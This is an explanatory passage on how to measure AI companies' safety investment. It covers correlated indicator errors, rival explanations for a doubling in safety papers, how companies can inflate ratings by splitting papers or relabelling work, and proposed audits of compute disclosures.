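Three indicators whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6 provide as much information as 3 ÷ 2.2, or about 1.4, independent indicators. Ten would be equivalent to only about 1.6, and no number could exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Adding one indicator with unrelated errors of the same variance, perhaps a payroll figure, to the original three would raise the total from 1.4 to 2.4 if the analyst weighted them properly.

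The formula uses the correlation between the *errors*, which outsiders can't observe. Good indicators should be correlated anyway, because they measure the same thing. Suppose two indicators have a correlation of 0.8 across companies. If true investment has four times the variance of the errors, the errors are uncorrelated and the agreement is reassuring. If the two variances are equal, the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The indicators agree equally well in both cases, but a direct record of spending for even a few companies would help to distinguish them.

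The formula also leaves out any bias that all the indicators share, which averaging does not remove.

### If a company's safety papers double

The number of safety papers credited to a company is roughly its number of safety staff multiplied by results per person, the share of results published and the credit per paper. Suppose a company hires 25 percent more safety staff, AI tools let each person complete 20 percent more results, and the company publishes 80 percent of its results instead of 60 percent. If credit per paper stays the same, its paper count doubles (1.25 × 1.2 × 1.33 = 2), although its safety staff grew by only a quarter.

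A doubling can even happen with no increase in staff or money.

| Rival explanation | Observation that would separate it from higher spending |
|---|---|
| Chance | The count falls back the next year |
| The company publishes more of its existing research | Staff numbers stay flat, and many of the papers test older models |
| Papers take less work | Papers per author rise, often in other fields too |
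| Staff join more projects with outsiders | The author-weighted count hardly changes |
| The analyst has added a source or widened the definition | The rise disappears when the same rules apply to both years |
| The company has merged with another laboratory | The rise disappears when the earlier year includes both laboratories' papers |
| The company describes capabilities research as safety | Papers on the same topics appeared before under another label, and capabilities papers fall |

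Chance matters most when the numbers are small. If a company with constant effort publishes 18 safety papers over two years, there is about a 12 percent probability that at least 12 of them appear in the second year, which is at least twice as many as in the first. With 60 papers, the probability of at least a doubling is below 1 percent.

An analyst can check several of the other explanations using only the papers, by recounting them with fixed rules, dividing credit among each paper's authors and counting how many different employees wrote them. But a rise in the number of authors would not show that the safety team had grown, because existing researchers will also appear as authors for the first time if the company relaxes its publication policy. Records of staff or compute are needed to tell the two apart.

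### Once reviewers rate companies

Companies have more reason to influence an indicator once someone grades them on it. *Lab Safety Culture*, an online overview, reports that the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index assessed eight AI companies on 35 indicators and gave none an overall grade above C+. A company that wants a better grade can invest more in safety or work on the indicators that are easiest to improve.

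Suppose company A spends $100 million on safety research and publishes 50 papers, while company B spends $50 million and publishes 25. Their paper counts are proportional to their spending. If companies are then rated by paper count, B has a reason to split each study into two papers. It would then match A's 50 papers with half the spending. If A does the same, it leads again by 100 papers to 50. The ranking is correct again, but safety research seems to have doubled across the industry even though spending has not changed.

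Self-reports that nobody checks are the easiest measure to inflate. A company can publish principles or promise future spending just by writing a web page, and it can raise its reported percentage of safety work by classifying more of its work as safety. Changing job titles is almost as easy, and a company can advertise a safety job without having to fill it.

Papers take more effort, because someone has to write them and conferences reject most submissions. Using AI tools or splitting one study into several papers reduces that effort. A company can also raise its total cheaply by sponsoring outside researchers, because some counts include papers that mention its fellowship programme in the acknowledgements. Patents require legal fees and long waits for approval, although a company can buy existing ones, as Anthropic has.

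Compute should be among the hardest measures to inflate if auditors can check it. Companies could still misclassify projects, especially if they had to reserve compute for safety work. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed that idea. Dean and Larsen warn that, without explicit deception, companies can misclassify projects or move work to outside computers that the disclosure doesn't cover. They propose that companies state explicitly that they are doing neither.

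They also want companies to publish descriptions of a random sample of projects that they class as non-capabilities work, perhaps 30 at a time, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise from the company's description that a project was mislabelled.

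Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California requires, then moving to financial disclosures, where companies are liable for false statements. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, that may be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capabilities research. It would be too imprecise for estimating safety investment, because the hypothetical company in their sample disclosure uses only 4 percent of its compute for non-capabilities R&D.
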